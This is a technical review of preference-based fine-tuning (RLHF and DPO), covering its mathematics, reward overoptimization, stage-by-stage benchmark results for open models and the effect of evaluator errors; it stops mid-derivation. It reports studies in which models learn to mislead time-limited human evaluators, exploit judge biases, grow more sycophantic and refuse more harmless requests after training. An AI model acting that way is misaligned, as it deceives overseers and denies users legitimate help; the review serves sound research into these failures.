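# Which task properties predict the success of preference-based fine-tuning

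## How preference-based fine-tuning works and what counts as success

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. It comes late in training. Developers first train a network to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training usually starts from the SFT model, and the people who supply its data only need to compare answers, not write them.

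The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses the comparisons to train a scoring model and then trains the language model to score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places RLHF within a wider family of preference methods. The family also includes direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate scoring model.

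In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of Atari games and simulated robots and chose the better clip in each pair. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback, without a hand-written reward function. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general instructions. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

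### From comparisons to a score

The policy, written π(y | x), is the model being trained. It defines a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x. The reference model, π_ref, is the model before preference training, normally the SFT model.

The developer samples two answers to a prompt, often from the SFT model, and a labeler marks the better one. Stiennon and colleagues gathered about 65,000 such comparisons. The developer then trains a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number r(x, y). What connects these numbers to the labelers' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

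$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeler prefers the first answer. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting who wins from the gap between two players' ratings. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the answer the labeler chose and y_l the one they rejected.

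The formula assumes that only differences in score matter, so adding a constant to every answer's score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. It also assumes that preferences can be ranked on a single scale. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that this can fail because one person may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and because different annotators want different things. To account for careless mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that labelers answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. A choice between two answers also doesn't record how much better the preferred one was.

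### Training the policy

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The second term is a penalty for leaving the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π/π_ref); it is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely gives. The coefficient β sets the price. The penalty has two purposes: it keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model learned to score, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring reply. In RLHF the usual optimizer is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples answers from the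 policy, scores them and shifts probability towards the better ones.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, solve the equation for the reward, which gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

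and put that into the objective. What remains is β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π*.

In this solution, preference training reweights the reference model's answers. If one answer's reward exceeds another's by β, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by e, about 2.7. An answer that the reference model would never produce keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

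Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built DPO on the same rearrangement. The term β log Z(x) is hard to compute, since it sums over every possible answer, but it is identical for two answers to one prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. Substituting the remaining expression into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of π*, gives a loss on the policy itself:

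$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the policy's implied ranking of the two is more wrong. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum under the same assumptions. In practice they differ, partly because RLHF with PPO learns from answers sampled during training, while DPO normally learns from a fixed set.

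### Three rewards, and the gaps between them

A higher reward does not guarantee a better answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities that people often call "reward". True quality is what the developer wants, such as a program that works. Human approval is the judgment of evaluators, who have limited time and take shortcuts. The training reward is an automatic proxy for human approval that the policy is trained to maximize.

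The gap between the training reward and true quality causes overoptimization, in which the reward keeps rising past some point while true quality falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers, A, B and C, whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model mixes true quality (weight 0.6) with an irrelevant feature (weight 0.4) that is strong in C, and the resulting rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. C is the worst answer and has the highest reward, but it is rare. If the reference model gives the three answers probabilities of, say, 50%, 45% and 5%, the closed-form optimum behaves as follows.

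| Policy | Probability of A, B, C | Average training reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50%, 45%, 5% | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Optimum at β = 0.05 | 83%, 5%, 12% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Optimum at β = 0.005 | 15%, 0%, 85% | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Light optimization mostly moves probability from B to A, which improves quality. Heavy optimization leads the model to C. The reward was positively correlated with quality on the reference model's own answers, so checking it before training would not have revealed the problem.

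Real training runs show the same curve. Stiennon and colleagues optimized a series of policies to different degrees against one reward model and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. As optimization increased, labelers' preference for the policies' summaries rose and then fell, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' choices.

Human labels cost too much for finer measurement, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized policies against those models, and tracked both the smaller models' scores and the gold score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gold score followed d(a − b log d) under reinforcement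 learning. Under best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the smaller model scores highest, the gold score followed d(a − b d), which peaks at d = a/2b. Gold scores were better when the smaller models had more parameters or were trained on more comparisons. In their setting, the KL penalty had only the effect of stopping early, since the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy was the same with or without it.

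Adding preference data improves results slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the task as picking the best of many normally distributed draws using M comparisons and a KL budget K. They prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller. The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data, and squaring the number of comparisons raises the limit that the data set on the gain by a factor of about 1.4. In their experiments, which used 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the formula explained 99% of the variation in peak gold score for the smallest reward model. A plain logarithm fit nearly as well there, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact curve.

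DPO-type methods, which drop the separate reward model, still overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods well, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows overoptimization, though the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gains shrink with each round.

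True quality does not always decline, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample in which the training reward equals true quality plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but this does no harm because the answers are still ranked correctly. According to Gao and colleagues, if the error in the reward is independent of quality and both follow a normal distribution, part of the optimization goes toward increasing the noise, but true quality still goes up. Errors do damage when they are concentrated in the answers that optimization favors, and whether a reward model has such errors may well depend on the task.

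Because the gold model stands in for the labeler, the gold-model experiments measure how far the training reward drifts from approval but cannot detect approval drifting from the truth. Wen and colleagues measured the gap between approval and truth on tasks with known answers. In their programming task, a solution counted as correct if it passed every unit test (34 on average), human evaluators had ten minutes to judge each program, and the training reward was whether the program passed the two simplest tests. This reward predicted approval well, correlating with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one evaluator and another. After training, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. On questions about long passages, approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 points, depending on the reward model, again with almost no gain in correctness.

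### What counts as success

Success here means a gain in true quality over the SFT model on the same task:

$$\text{success} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}[R^*]$$

where R* is true quality. The measure of R* varies with the task: hidden unit tests for code, an answer key for questions of fact, careful judgement without a time limit where nothing better exists.

How much preference-based fine-tuning appears to help depends a good deal on the baseline. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) report scores by skill for one model at each stage of its training. On coding, the pretrained model scored 30.7, the SFT model 45.1, and the SFT model after DPO on the best overall of 14 preference datasets 45.9. Preference training therefore contributed 0.8 points of the 15.2-point gain over the pretrained model.

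Many papers instead report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the new model's answer. Because a win rate measures approval, it can rise even when both answers are wrong, and it reflects whatever the judge likes, such as longer answers. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization work, differences in length accounted for about a third of the preference gap between the largest feedback-trained model and its SFT counterpart. Correcting for length left a real but smaller improvement.

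Language models now do much of the judging, and their biases can be measured. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five models released in 2024 or 2025 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one formatted with markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type). Three of the judges chose markdown more often than plain prose by 68 to 76 percentage points, a fourth by 40 and the last by 10. Two human annotators, on a small sample, chose markdown only 57% of the time. Some judges favoured padded answers and one leaned towards shorter ones, while the order of presentation, a well-known source of bias in older models, had little effect. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) found no correlation between the preferences of such judges and concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. When similar judges also supply the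 training signal, a policy can learn to exploit their biases, as *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns, and an evaluation that shares those biases will score the result as an improvement.

Preference training can clearly improve on SFT and still do worse than training on verifiable rewards, so the two comparisons are separate. A program computes verifiable rewards by running tests, matching an answer or checking a proof. These rewards are much closer to true quality than the preference signal, but they are possible only where such a program exists, which excludes tasks such as writing a condolence letter. Christiano and colleagues made a similar comparison between preference-trained agents and agents that received the real game score. Their aim was for the preference-trained agents to do nearly as well, not better.

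Four properties of a task may predict success in this sense. Evaluator expertise is how reliably the judge prefers the better answer under the actual conditions of judging. Checkability is how well a program or written criteria can establish the quality of an output. Output-space entropy, as a property of the task, is how widely probability spreads over different good answers. It is higher for a wedding toast, which has many good versions, than for a long division problem, which has one correct answer. Reasoning horizon is the number of dependent steps between the prompt and the outcome the evaluator judges.

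## Where preference training has improved models and where it has not

The gains from preference training were uneven from the start. In a summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues, evaluators preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter version of an instruction-following model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. The model also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 when working from a supplied text. But its scores fell on several standard benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF stage recovered much of that loss.

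GPT-4 scored about the same on exams before and after RLHF. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report, its average on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. The earlier model was the pretrained one, so the 0.3-point difference includes the effect of any other fine-tuning. After RLHF, the model's confidence in an answer was also a less reliable guide to whether the answer was right.

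### One model, 14 preference datasets

These early results came from different models trained on different data, so it is hard to tell how much of the unevenness is due to the tasks. Ivison and colleagues kept the starting model fixed. They used DPO to train Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter SFT model built on Llama 2, on each of 14 preference datasets separately. The preferences came from human choices, upvotes scraped from the web, or judgements by language models. They then scored each resulting model on 11 benchmarks in six groups.

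| Group | What the benchmarks test | SFT model | Range over 14 datasets | Best dataset overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 55.4 | 54.7–55.7 | 55.3 |
| Reasoning | School word problems (GSM8K), hard puzzles | 47.8 | 46.0–50.9 | 50.9 |
| Coding | Short programs, run against tests | 45.1 | 37.7–46.6 | 45.9 |
| Truthfulness | Questions that invite a common misconception (TruthfulQA) | 56.6 | 54.7–69.3 | 69.3 |
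| Safety | Toxic output, needless refusals | 91.8 | 58.1–93.1 | 91.9 |
| Instruction following | Judged chat answers, exact formatting rules | 44.2 | 43.4–52.8 | 52.8 |

Factuality stayed within one point of its starting value with all 14 datasets. Instruction following improved with 13 of them and truthfulness with 12. Coding improved with seven datasets, by at most 1.5 points, and declined with the other seven, by up to 7.4 points.

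UltraFeedback was the best dataset overall. In it, a language model scores each answer separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and the answer with the higher average wins. The same data with a single overall score did slightly worse. HelpSteer, which also uses separate scores, has only about 9,000 examples but produced nearly the same average performance as a general human-preference dataset 17 times larger.

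Safety depended most on whose preferences were used for training. Chatbot Arena is a public website where volunteers put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Training on its 2024 votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1 and raised instruction following by 6.5 points. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers. If so, the model learned the voters' preferences, which conflicted with what the safety benchmarks measured.

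Part of the weakness in code and reasoning came from the algorithm. The team repeated the experiment on five datasets, most of them cut to about 61,000 examples, and compared DPO with PPO. PPO did better by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but worse by 2.5 on truthfulness. The two were about equal on instruction following and factuality. Coding scores ended above the SFT model's on all five datasets with PPO, but below it on three with DPO. The PPO models were also much more likely to write out intermediate steps on mathematics problems.

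A better reward model improved mathematics but little else. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the policy's GSM8K score from 53 to 58 (the SFT model had scored 46), but raised its average over all the benchmarks only from 62.2 to 62.8. Using a 70-billion-parameter reward model and drawing the training prompts from the GSM8K training set raised the GSM8K score to 62, the largest mathematical gain in the study. With further training, judged chat scores kept rising while scores on GSM8K and exact instruction following fell.

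The broad pattern held with a different base model. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, DPO raised truthfulness by 12.2 points and instruction following by 7.8, while reasoning fell by 2.4 and coding by 0.8. Factuality rose by 1.4, slightly better than with the earlier base model.

### Newer open models, stage by stage

Since then, several groups have released their models at every stage of post-training, so comparing the models just before and after preference training gives a direct estimate of what it added. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) took Llama 3.1 models of three sizes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) followed the same order for its Instruct models, which answer directly, and its Think models, which first write a long reasoning trace. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues,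 2026) put DPO after reinforcement learning, so DPO had to improve on a model that had already learned from verifiable rewards.

The table gives the change in points from the stage before DPO to the stage after it.

| Model | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Exact instructions (IFEval) | MATH | Code (HumanEval+) | MMLU | Fact recall (PopQA) | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | +21.1 | +8.3 | +10.5 | −2.8 | +2.8 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
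| Tülu 3 70B | +23.3 | +0.5 | +8.6 | +1.1 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −5.4 |
| Tülu 3 405B | +19.4 | +2.6 | −3.5 | +0.6 | +2.2 | −0.3 | −2.2 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | +21.5 | +0.3 | +14.5 | +3.1 | +2.0 | +4.2 | +0.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | +27.5 | −0.4 | +12.2 | +4.9 | +2.9 | +4.8 | −3.2 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | +6.7 | −2.0 | −2.0 | +3.2 | −0.1 | +3.9 | +1.9 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | +9.5 | −3.3 | +0.3 | +1.6 | −0.1 | +3.9 | +0.5 |
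| Apertus 1.5 8B | +12.1 | +3.8 | +4.9 | −2.8 | +4.1 | – | – |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | +33.5 | −1.0 | +7.0 | −3.2 | +5.2 | – | – |

The three families use different test set-ups, and the Apertus code figures come from HumanEval, the older and easier version of the test, so the columns are more reliable for the direction of a change than for its exact size. Small changes also mean little, because scores drift between repeated runs. Ettinger and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 0.9 points for IFEval and 1.2 for AlpacaEval, but only about 0.25 for MATH.

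Chat scores improved in all nine models, usually by more than any other scores. A language model judges AlpacaEval, the chat benchmark, so these gains measure that model's approval. Later training can undo them. Olmo 3 Think 32B rose from 69.1 to 78.6 with DPO, then was back at 69.1 after an extended run of reinforcement learning.

The newer results differ most from the older ones in mathematics. Scores on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, rose by 5 to 15 points in six of the nine models. Two of the three exceptions are Think models that had already scored above 94% before DPO. Both improved on the harder 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, where the 7B model went from 57.6 to 62.7 and the 32B from 66.2 to 70.7. The third exception, Tülu 3 405B, lost 3.5 points on MATH, but reinforcement learning then raised it above its SFT score.

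Code scores improved less consistently. On LiveCodeBench, which uses contest programming problems, DPO raised the 32B Instruct model from 35.4 to 49.6 and the 7B Think model from 67.8 to 75.1, but the 7B Instruct model fell from 20.0 to 18.8. Apertus 70B's score fell on HumanEval but rose 5.8 points on MBPP, though both are sets of short programming tasks. Ettinger and colleagues also saw code scores fall when they raised the share of code prompts in the preference data.

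MMLU scores rose by 2 to 5 points in every model outside the Think series. But the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 evaluations let a model reason in writing before it picks an option, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the model has stored more facts. PopQA, which asks short factual questions, often about obscure people and things, is closer to a test of plain recall. On PopQA, DPO left Tülu 3's scores unchanged or slightly lower, while all four Olmo 3 models gained about 4 points. The reinforcement learning that followed reversed some or all of that gain. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B finished at 14.1, below the 16.5 it had after SFT.

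### The pairs behind the gains in mathematics

The chosen and rejected answers in the Olmo 3 preference data differ more than those in most earlier datasets. Ettinger and colleagues first updated their previous method by having GPT-4.1 score answers from newer, stronger models. Training on this data gave an average of 55.4 over nine benchmarks, compared with 55.5 for the old data and 51.9 for the SFT model. They concluded that nearly all the new answers were good, which left little contrast between the chosen and rejected ones. Adding answers from weak models and always rejecting the lowest-scored answer raised the average to 57.4.

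A cruder recipe, which always marks a 32-billion-parameter model's answer as better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's, did about as well, averaging 57.6. The two kinds of pair helped different tasks. On MATH, the size-based pairs raised the SFT score from 65.5 to 79.1, and the judged pairs raised it to 72.6. On IFEval, the size-based pairs lowered the score from 83.2 to 78.6, while the judged pairs lowered it by less than a point. Combining both kinds of pair gave the best average, 60.4.

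Ettinger and colleagues tested whether the gain came from imitating the larger model's strong answers by continuing SFT on the chosen answers alone, using a development version of the 7B Think model. The average over ten benchmarks dropped from 70.3 to 64.5, and every benchmark got worse. DPO on pairs containing those same answers raised the average to 72.9, so imitation does not explain the gain. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) matched Tülu 3's results on a suite of 11 benchmarks even with chosen answers from a model of only 3 billion parameters.

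The best amount of data varies by task. Chat and logic-puzzle scores stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME scores were still rising after the other two had begun to fall. Larger models tend to write longer answers, so the pairs also train the policy to write at length, which helps on mathematics benchmarks. When the Olmo team limited the difference in length between the two answers in each chat pair, the Instruct model scored lower on mathematics after DPO, but it was more pleasant to use and did better after reinforcement learning.

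### Compared with verifiable rewards

Ettinger and colleagues ran DPO and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards from the same 7B Think SFT model.

| Benchmark | SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then verifiable rewards | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
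| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |

On competition mathematics and code, DPO did as well as verifiable rewards or better, but this comes from a single run in which reinforcement learning stopped after 1,000 steps. On the 32B model, training for 2,300 steps instead of 750 raised the AIME 2025 score from 72.5 to 78.1, and performance had still not levelled off. For the 32B Instruct model, DPO raised the AIME 2025 score from 8.2 to 23.3, and the verifiable-reward stage then raised it to 57.9. At 7B, the two stages added similar amounts on that test, 13.2 points and 12.1. The table supports the conclusion that preference pairs can teach useful mathematics and code early on and leave a good starting point for the stage that checks answers.

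IFEval, however, uses rules that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. Preference training lowered the IFEval score, whereas training with verifiable rewards raised it by 5 points. The same happened on IFBench, a related test with unfamiliar rules, for both sizes of Think model.

Preference training can avoid this loss, as Xu and colleagues showed in a direct comparison on Apertus 8B. The model scored 80.2 on IFEval after SFT and 80.0 after ordinary DPO on a fixed set of pairs. Online DPO, which samples new answers from the current policy and has a judge model pick the best and worst, reached 86.1. The judge scored only how helpful each answer was and ran no checks. Reinforcement learning with a program that checks the rules reached 85.8 on IFEval. It scored slightly higher than online DPO on Multi-IF, a version with several turns and languages, at 83.0 to 81.4. Reinforcement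 learning followed by online DPO gave the highest scores on both tests.

### Tool use and formal reasoning

Preference training produced one of its largest gains outside chat in tool use. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests whether a model picks the right function and fills in the right values. DPO raised the score of Apertus 8B from 39.8 to 52.9 and that of Apertus 70B from 43.5 to 56.0. The Apertus reinforcement learning stage had left out tool-use prompts, so there may have been more room to improve. The two Olmo 3 Instruct models gained at most 1.6 points on the same benchmark, but they gained 3 to 6 points in accuracy when tested on answering questions with access to web or scientific literature search.

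*Sequent-Prover* (2026) reports that DPO improved slightly on SFT in formal reasoning, where a solver program checks the conclusion. At 27 billion parameters, DPO raised the rate of verified correct answers by 4.6 percentage points, but it barely widened the range of problems the models could solve at all. At 4 billion parameters, the SFT and DPO models solved 7,213 of the same problems, while the DPO model alone solved another 25 and the SFT model alone another 8. Olmo 3 looks different, because the DPO version of the 7B Think model solved more AIME problems than the SFT version even when each had up to 32 attempts. DPO had therefore widened the range of problems the model could solve, as well as making existing successes more frequent.

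### Costs that the capability scores miss

Safety scores fell after DPO at all three sizes of Tülu 3 and for the larger Olmo 3 Instruct model. In Apertus, scores on bias and toxic language benchmarks improved, but the models also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. Refusing more often can improve a model's safety scores while lowering its scores on tests of usefulness.

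The effect on truthfulness is also less clear than TruthfulQA scores suggest. Those scores rose by 9 and 12 points in the two smaller Tülu 3 models, in line with the earlier results. But *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) finds that confident errors became more common in open models, including Tülu 3, as training went from SFT to DPO and then to verifiable rewards. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the rate at which Olmo 3 7B wrongly sides with the user more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The size-based pairs, which improved mathematics most, produced more of this agreement than the GPT-judged pairs when each set was used alone. Benchmark averages also don't measure how varied a model's answers are, which *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examines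 across 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints.

### The pattern by type of task

- Successes: summarization, open-ended chat, questions that invite a common misconception, and mathematics in most recent models that answer without a long reasoning trace.
- Failures: exam knowledge in the 13B experiments, recall of obscure facts in Tülu 3, exact instruction following in the Olmo 3 Think models, and resistance to agreeing with a mistaken user in Olmo 3 7B.
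- Mixed cases: code, exact instruction following in other models, recall of facts in Olmo 3, tool use, formal reasoning, and safety.

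## How competent the evaluators must be

Evaluator expertise, as defined earlier, depends on a judge's time, sources and tools as well as on the person. QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, shows how much these conditions matter. Its answer key comes from panels of three to five readers who had no time limit. Wen and colleagues gave experienced readers the same passages, which average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but only three minutes per question. The readers saw a model's argument and had to decide which of two options was correct. Even before the model had any preference training, they were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

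Labeling errors can be random or systematic. Random errors, such as misclicks, can't be predicted from the prompt or the answers. Systematic errors follow a pattern, as when labelers regularly prefer the more confident answer or overlook a certain type of bug. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two, but they affect training very differently because a reward model learns patterns.

### Same accuracy, different outcomes

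Suppose every prompt has one right answer and one wrong answer, and the SFT model gives each half the time. On four fifths of the prompts, evaluators prefer the right answer 80% of the time. The remaining fifth are misleading, perhaps because they touch on a popular misconception, and evaluators prefer the right answer to those only 30% of the time. The evaluators' overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70%.

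If evaluators choose the right answer with probability p, a Bradley–Terry reward model that fits their choices exactly gives it a lead of log(p/(1 − p)). That is 1.39 points on ordinary prompts and −0.85 on misleading ones. Putting this into the closed-form optimum gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{right})}{\pi^*(\text{wrong})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{right})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{wrong})}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

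The table compares these evaluators with another group who are right 70% of the time on every prompt. Each figure is the share of the trained model's answers that are right.

| β | Evaluators 70% right everywhere | Mixed evaluators: ordinary prompts | Mixed evaluators: misleading prompts | Mixed evaluators: all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 80% | 30% | 70% |
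| 0.5 | 84% | 94% | 16% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |

At β = 1 the model is right exactly as often as its evaluators. With a weaker penalty it moves towards whichever answer most of them prefer, so it can become far more reliable than any of them. On the misleading prompts the same process makes it give the wrong answer almost every time. A developer who looked only at the overall score would see it rise from 50% to 80%. Starting with a better model gives little protection. At β = 0.1, a model that began with 80% right answers on the misleading prompts would end below 0.1%.

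Collecting more votes per prompt also makes the majority label more accurate on ordinary prompts and less accurate on misleading ones. If five evaluators judge independently, their majority is right 94% of the time on ordinary prompts and 16% of the time on misleading ones.

The example assumes that the reward model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. A cruder reward model might apply what it learned on ordinary prompts to all of them, and the policy would then do better. Under these idealized conditions, evaluators need to be right more than half the time on every kind of prompt that the reward model can distinguish. They may meet this condition with only mediocre average accuracy, and can fail to meet it even when their average is high.

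### How much random error training tolerates

Experiments with artificially flipped labels mostly suggest that preference training can tolerate a lot of random error. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), human labelers made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons. Simulated mistakes at those rates had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. For language models, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports a win rate still above 50% when 45% of the labels were wrong. Additional errors did more damage when the error rate was already high. Below 30% wrong labels, a ten-point rise in the error rate lowered performance by less than ten points, but above 40% the same rise could lower it by 20 to 30. Training on completely random labels made the model worse,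 with a win rate below 50%.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) explains this shape with a theory covering DPO and related methods. The theory assumes that each label is flipped with probability ε, independently of everything else. If the model's internal representations separate the preferred kind of answer from the other kind well, the trained model ranks new pairs almost perfectly until ε is close to one half. If the separation is poor, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Ignoring slower-growing factors, that is about six times as many comparisons at 30% error as with perfect labels, 25 times as many at 40%, and 100 times as many at 45%.

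Tests of the theory on Llama 3.1 8B used statements that express one attitude or its opposite. Accuracy held up at higher error rates for "willingness to make acausal trades", which the model separated well, than for "desire to remove safety precautions", which it separated less well. An instruction-tuned version of the model was more robust, and a smaller model less so. How much error training can tolerate therefore depends partly on the model. These tests measured how well the model ranks pairs, which is easier than generating good answers.

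Reward models trained on random labels can still favor longer answers, however. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences from Anthropic, after swapping the labels on up to half of the pairs. As the share of swapped labels rose to 50%, the correlation between score and answer length grew from 0.16 to 0.39. With half the labels swapped, they no longer indicate which answer is better, so the scores depended more on length, and a policy can exploit this by writing longer answers.

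Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on held-out pairs, the usual check, by only 0.9 points. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving at 16% swapped labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. The gain in quality shrank as more labels were swapped and disappeared at 50%, although every reward model's scores for its own picks kept rising. Wu measured quality with the reward model trained on the unswapped labels. Those labels also contain errors, since Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of HH-RLHF labels are wrong.

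The effect of errors also depends on which pairs they fall on. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward signal almost vanished, but swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. *Impact of Preference Noise* found no significant difference between the three types of noise it simulated, which does not fully agree with Wu's result. If Wu's result holds more widely, real errors will do more damage than random flips at the same rate, because people are most likely to be unsure about pairs with small gaps.

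### Errors that training amplifies

Agreement with the user is a well-studied systematic error. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze how a bias in the labels becomes a larger bias in the model. Let q be the share of the reference model's answers that endorse a belief the user has expressed. When optimization begins, this share changes at a rate given by the covariance, under the reference model, between endorsing the belief and the learned reward. In the notation of the closed-form optimum,

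$$\left.\frac{d\,\Pr(\text{endorse})}{d(1/\beta)}\right|_{1/\beta=0} = q(1-q)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{endorse}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}\big)$$

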